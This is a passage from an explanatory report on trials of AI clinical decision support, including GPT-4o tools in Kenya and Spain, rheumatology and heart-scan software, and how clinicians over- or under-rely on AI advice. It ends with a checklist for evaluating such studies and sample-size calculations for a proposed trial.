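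These figures provide little evidence about over-reliance because they cover only visits in which the software objected. An officer may also trust a green check mark too much. In the 2025 study, reviewers found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with green for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with red. The colors were informative, but an officer who took green to mean that the treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time by the reviewers' standard.

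### Why better plans may not change the next two weeks

In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, with about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. Treatment failures did not clearly fall as well, and several things could explain why.

Most of the patients would have recovered anyway. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care at the start, and about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says much of primary care deals with conditions that get better with little treatment. If a quarter of the failures came from errors by the officer, and the tool prevented 15% of those, it would prevent fewer than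 1 failure per 1,000 patients, or three or four among the 4,693 in the AI group. Another co-author, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. But the trial found no sign that officers with the tool diagnosed or treated high blood pressure more often, or improved their use of antibiotics and malaria drugs. This is a reason to be cautious about the better ratings, because officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, and a better note may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing. Actions such as starting a drug are harder to improve by copying. The trial did find that spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

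Return visits are also an imperfect measure of bad care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a drug, even one they don't need. If so, a tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

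Finally, the control group may have been unusually good. Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, at nearly all the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, as the falling number of first alerts suggests, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect at a clinic that has never used it.

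### A live assistant in simulated consultations

Another GPT-4o tool helped doctors diagnose simulated patients. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, the tool listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions the doctor might ask. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 22.6). The gain for the first diagnosis alone was 9.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

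The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations, but the doctor couldn't see it. Those consultations indicate how often doctors would have agreed with the software anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the software's main suggestion.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Software wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

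Seeing the software's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 17 percentage points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The doctors did better because the software was right more often than wrong, and they showed no sign of being able to tell which suggestions to accept. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the study is only weak evidence of over-reliance. Doctors using the software did not do significantly better than the software alone.

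The benefit seemed concentrated in the harder half of the cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter and 31 points in the next hardest, barely changed in the third, and fell by 8 points in the easiest. But difficulty was measured by how badly doctors did without the assistant, and there were only a few attempts at each case, so part of the pattern may be regression to the mean.

The comparison also gave the assistant an advantage, because the doctors without it could not look anything up. The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

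### Faster, with no gain in accuracy

The ALLIANCE trial used a stricter comparison. It gave three written cases of rheumatic disease to 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with European certification for medical use. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. The figures below come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

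| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% (difference not significant) |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by 11 points with Prof. Valmed and by the same amount in the control group, which used an ordinary search but took more than twice as long. Saving almost two minutes per case is valuable if the diagnoses are no worse, but three cases are too few to establish that.

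The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so physicians using it did no better than the software. The researchers reported substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the reverse of what the red alerts in Kenya suggest, possibly because most of these physicians were working on rare diseases outside their specialty and had little basis for disagreeing. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, still far above their accuracy.

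Cardiologists reading heart scans also saved time, but they were much harder to persuade. Severe aortic stenosis narrows a heart valve so much that the patient may need a new one. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five American cardiologists read 200 past heart ultrasounds, each once with software and once without. The software flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of the 50 moderate cases and none of the 50 mild or normal ones.

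With this advice, the cardiologists detected 83.8% of the severe cases, up from 79.4%, but the improvement was not significant (95% CI −0.4 to 9.2 points). They took 4.5 minutes per scan instead of 6.0, and their decisions about which patients to refer for more tests improved significantly. Most of the missed cases were a type in which the pressure difference across the valve is deceptively low, and the cardiologists still missed many of these even when the software flagged them.

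The five cardiologists responded very differently. Two became significantly more accurate. One hardly changed, according to the paper's text, though a table lists the same person's accuracy as having worsened. When the researchers excluded this cardiologist, the improvement for the other four was significant. That analysis doesn't strengthen the main result, because removing the person who benefited least will make almost any tool look better. A hospital also can't limit the software to doctors who will follow its advice until it knows who they are.

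The cardiologists would have been more accurate in this study if they had always followed the software, which was right on 182 of the 200 scans. But its perfect score on severe cases probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because it automatically applies guideline thresholds for valve measurements and the researchers used similar thresholds to select the severe cases. In an earlier American test, it detected 82% of severe cases. The software's maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the study and employs one of the researchers.

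### The average effect, and what happened to explanations

A meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies, published between January 2020 and June 2026, of physicians diagnosing with and without a language model. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that the average effect was g = 0.22 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an average physician with a language model would do better than about 59% of physicians without one.

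This is a small but fairly secure gain. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports almost the same figure, 0.20, for an earlier version with 15 studies, so adding 27 studies and a year of newer models barely changed the average. The narrow interval applies only to that average, and results varied widely between specialties and models. The figure measures augmentation, not complementarity, and most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases.

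The new studies add little evidence on whether explanations help. AI Consult gave a reason with each alert and the Spanish assistant gave brief reasons for its diagnoses, but everyone with access to either tool saw them. The studies therefore can't show whether the officers would have followed fewer alerts, or the doctors fewer wrong suggestions, without the reasons. The aortic stenosis study didn't compare advice with and without explanations either, although its researchers suggest that cardiologists might need explanations before they trust the software. The published accounts of ALLIANCE describe no such comparison.

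*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 53 of which involved explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported that these features made the software easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy, and 22 reported that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. Some studies fall into both groups, and the counts are not weighted by study size or quality.

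Of the 140 studies, 86% reported a positive result on their chosen outcome, usually a short-term measure such as accuracy or reading time. Even among the 26 studies about treatment decisions, only four measured what happened to patients in real care.

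## Telling which studies answer the question, and designing a better one

A hospital can't learn much by counting positive results when 86% of studies report one on an outcome their researchers chose. It has to find the few studies that show whether explanations or context help experts tell good advice from bad. Quality ratings help narrow the search but aren't enough to identify those studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. According to the review, the most rigorous of these randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. But the participants weren't experts, and one kind of explanation scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction, which may have little to do with accuracy.

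### Seven questions to ask about a study

**Were the participants experts at the task?** Experts can check an explanation against knowledge that other people lack. Their skill also determines whether they or the software are more accurate. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first diagnosis was right for 50% of 127 brain tumors, compared with 69% for two board-certified radiologists and 48% for three trainees. The software was less accurate than the radiologists but about as accurate as the trainees, so a result from one group may not apply to the other. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) used an AI, tissue samples and diseases that were all invented. This kept participants' prior beliefs out of the experiment, as intended, but it also removed the medical knowledge a doctor would use to check the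 advice.

**Was the algorithm real or simulated?** Researchers who simulate advice decide which cases it gets wrong, and so how easy the errors are to catch. One of the deliberately biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to Michigan Medicine. This is a good test of whether clinicians notice a particular flaw, but it can't show how often the software a hospital buys will have such a flaw.

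**Did the study report how the algorithm performed alone?** Without this figure, readers can't tell whether experts using the algorithm outperformed both the experts and the algorithm alone (complementarity) or only the experts alone (augmentation). Strong and colleagues found it in only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. For a fair comparison, the experts and the algorithm also need the same information. In the brain tumor study, the language models received structured radiology reports along with the images, while the doctors saw only the images and basic demographic information. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore have come from the work of the people who wrote the reports.

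**Did the researchers vary the explanation separately from the advice?** If the explanation always comes last, its effect is mixed up with practice and fatigue. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the 116 clinicians in the earlier melanoma study diagnosed the same lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation too. The 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with and without heat maps also went through the conditions in sequence. Another problem is that the wording of the explanation can change the advice itself, as it did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

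**Was the advice wrong at a realistic rate?** If the advice is never wrong, as in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, anything that makes people agree with it will look helpful. If it is wrong too often, participants may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can weight the two figures by its own software's error rate. The weighted estimate still assumes that people would react to each piece of advice the same way if errors were rarer.

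**Did participants learn the right answers?** Without outcome feedback, an experiment measures how people use software that is new to them. Berger and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decisions gave feedback. But immediate feedback after every case is unrealistic, because few clinics can provide it.

**Was the outcome accuracy, trust or patient health?** Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used participants' own ratings and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's performance. Ratings can show what clinicians like, but they may not reflect accuracy. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants found a box drawn around the suspicious area easiest to understand, with an average rating of 3.67, compared with 3.24 for the diagnosis alone and 2.73 for a heat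 map. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated all three kinds of written advice about equally helpful, although they were more accurate with some kinds than with others. Studies that use written cases can measure accuracy, but not the effect on patients' health. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined software for detecting blood clots in the lungs in actual use, and found that the number of cases per radiologist doubled without significantly higher patient mortality.

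### Ten studies against the checklist

The table leaves out feedback because it is so rare that the column would be nearly empty.

| Study | Participants | Advice | Algorithm alone | Explanation or context varied separately | Advice wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | hospital clinicians | real models, some deliberately biased | not a main result | yes, heat maps | biased model in half of advised cases | accuracy |
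| Xu and colleagues | the public; primary care physicians | real | yes | yes, four displays | 17%; about 21% | accuracy |
| Kayser and colleagues | doctors and students, not radiologists | real, on selected X-rays | yes | yes, four displays | 30% | accuracy |
| Spitzer and colleagues | radiologists | real | yes | no, accuracy changed with the format | 20–35% | accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues (arrows) | radiologists and other physicians | written by a radiologist | 100% by design | yes, arrows | never | accuracy |
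| Chanda and colleagues (2025 melanoma study) | dermatologists | real | yes, on a larger set | no, explanation always came second | about 14% | accuracy |
| Agarwal and colleagues | radiologists | real, given as probabilities | yes | yes, patient history | not applicable | accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | primary care physicians | fictional | no | yes, facts about the model | not scored | confidence and trust |
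| Cusacovich and colleagues | family doctors | real | yes | no, reasons always shown | 38% | accuracy |
| Agweyu and colleagues (AI Consult) | clinical officers | real | no | no, reasons always shown | about 4% of reviewed red alerts | patient health |

For explanations, Xu and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues come closest to meeting this whole checklist, but neither group tested specialists in the task. Agarwal and colleagues provide the best test of context, though only of facts about the patient. The AI Consult trial fails the checklist because it can't isolate the effect of the reasons, but it is still the best guide of these studies for a clinic deciding whether to install the tool.

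### Could participants have known the best decision?

Even a study that does well on all seven questions may not justify calling its participants biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024, which appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that researchers can call participants biased only if the participants had been given enough information to work out the best decision. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided sensibly, even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a radiologist who follows wrong advice may have made the best choice given what she knew.

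The best decision is the action with the highest expected score:

expected score of an action = Σ over possible states of Pr(state | information) × score(action, state).

To calculate it, participants need to know which actions and states are possible, how the researchers will score each combination, and how likely each state is given what they see. Suppose software correctly identifies 90% of cancers and 90% of healthy patients. If 1 in 100 patients has cancer, a warning is right only about 8% of the time. If half have cancer, it is right 90% of the time. If a scan makes sense above a 17% chance of cancer, as in the earlier example, a radiologist with no other information should dismiss the warning in the first group and accept it in the second. If researchers tell her only that the software is "90% accurate," she can't know whether to order a scan.

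Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants made decisions that could be scored against a right answer, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions. Only 7 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged decisions by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. These experiments came from computing conferences, so medical studies may do better or worse.

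Studies commonly made the mistake of telling participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showing them cases on which its accuracy was different. Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did this on purpose, describing the AI as 96% accurate before making it fail. Participants who believed the figure had good reason to keep following the AI for a while. The experiment therefore shows that a failing AI can make doctors less accurate, but not that the doctors were irrational to follow it.

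Given this criticism, researchers can't blame automation bias each time someone follows wrong advice. Counting how often this happens is still useful. And if researchers randomly assign heat maps and accuracy rises, the heat maps caused the rise, whatever participants knew.

A reasonable reply is that clinics often withhold this information too, and doctors rarely get the feedback they need to work it out. An experiment that explained everything would therefore test conditions few doctors work in.

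Hullman and colleagues answer that leaving information out of an experiment does not recreate the clinic. People at work have their own goals and a sense of what is common, but they can't be expected to bring the right ones to an artificial task. In the 2025 melanoma study, for example, half the images were melanomas. Dermatologists who assumed the much lower rate they see in practice would have diagnosed melanoma too rarely, even if their reasoning was sound.

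Both arguments have merit, and a researcher doesn't have to choose between them. The disputed information is a form of context, so a trial can give it to only half the participants. Comparing the two groups would show whether clinics should start providing it.

Full information also makes it possible to find out where performance is lost. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources:

- starting with the wrong idea of how common each condition is
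- failing to extract the information on the screen
- combining it incorrectly with what one already believed
- choosing the wrong action for one's beliefs

An explanation that is easier to read could help radiologists understand the information on the screen, but it would not stop a radiologist who already understands the software's prediction from counting the same shadow twice, once in their own reading of the image and once through the prediction.

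### Crossing explanation with context

Suppose a hospital wants to test two additions to its software's advice: a named feature as the explanation, and a briefing on how common cancer is among the test patients and where the software is weak. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, run the software on them once, and note where it was right and wrong. This gives the algorithm-alone score.
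2. Randomly assign radiologists to four groups, which see the advice with nothing added, with the explanation, with the briefing, or with both. The advice on each X-ray is the same for everyone.
3. Tell all four groups how much a missed cancer and a false alarm will count.
4. Ask for a judgment and a confidence rating before the advice appears, then for a final decision.
5. Report the reliance patterns and the accuracy of each group separately for right and wrong advice.

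The first judgments give the expert-alone score. The confidence ratings show whether people are more confident when they are right, a check that Campagner and colleagues recommend. All four groups need to see the advice at the same point. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice when it came first, so a difference in timing could look like an effect of the explanation.

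These invented results come from software that is right on 80% of the X-rays:

| Shown with the advice | Accuracy when advice is right | Accuracy when advice is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 50% | 78.8% |
| Explanation | 91% | 46% | 82.0% |
| Briefing | 86% | 60% | 80.8% |
| Both | 90% | 62% | 84.4% |

Radiologists are more accurate overall with the explanation than with the briefing, but only because the explanation makes them agree with the software more. If the software were wrong on 40% of X-rays and the radiologists reacted in the same way, accuracy would be higher with the briefing (75.6%) than with the explanation (73.0%). When the advice is wrong, adding the explanation lowers accuracy by 4 points without the briefing but raises it by 2 points with the briefing. A trial of the explanation alone would not have shown this, and the hospital might have rejected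 an explanation that its radiologists could use well once they knew the software's weaknesses.

### How many clinicians and how many cases

The figures in this part are illustrative. A pilot study should replace the assumptions before anyone recruits participants.

Suppose the trial should detect a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With a 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

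n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

If each clinician reads 20 cases, this looks like 55 clinicians per group. But 20 decisions by one person tell us less than 20 decisions by different people, because some clinicians are consistently better than others. With a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same clinician, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

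That makes about 2,130 decisions, or 106 clinicians per group. Spitzer and colleagues had 23 to 30.

With four groups, the total number of clinicians needed depends on the question. If the briefing doesn't change the explanation's effect, the researchers can compare everyone who saw the explanation with everyone who didn't, and 212 clinicians are enough. Comparing any two of the four groups takes 424 in total. Testing whether the briefing changes the explanation's effect by 5 points takes about 850, because that estimate combines the random error of all four groups.

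Wrong advice is harder still to study, because there is less of it. If the software is wrong on 20% of cases, each clinician provides only four useful decisions:

| Difference to detect | Decisions used per clinician | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 75%, all cases | 20 | 106 |
| 50% against 40%, wrong advice only | 4 | 111 |
| 50% against 45%, wrong advice only | 4 | 449 |

A trial large enough to detect a 5-point effect overall can therefore detect only effects of 10 points or more when the advice is wrong. Those cases matter most for judging explanations. Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues' confidence interval for the benefit of heat maps on biased advice was about ten points wide. If half of the 20 cases had wrong advice, a trial with 226 clinicians per group could detect a 5-point effect on those cases, but the clinicians would be using software much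 worse than a hospital would buy.

Adding clinicians also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. An explanation may help a lot with one X-ray and mislead people about the next. Suppose its effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 cases, the average effect then has a standard error of 15 / √20, or 3.4 points, from the choice of cases alone. Even with unlimited clinicians, the 95% interval would extend more than 6 points on either side of the estimate. The trial with 106 clinicians per group has 80% power if its conclusion is limited to those 20 X-rays, but about 26% if the conclusion is about X-rays in general.

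Adding X-rays is cheaper than adding radiologists. If the hospital draws a different random 20 X-rays for each clinician from a pool of 200, statistical power rises to about 67% without anyone reading more. All the groups should draw from the same pool in the same way, with the same share of wrong advice.

Few hospitals could recruit even 212 radiologists, but several could use the same pool of X-rays and the same protocol, then combine their results. To do this, they would have to publish every decision along with the clinician and case it belongs to. Berger and colleagues found very few public datasets that include such data, and they call for its release.
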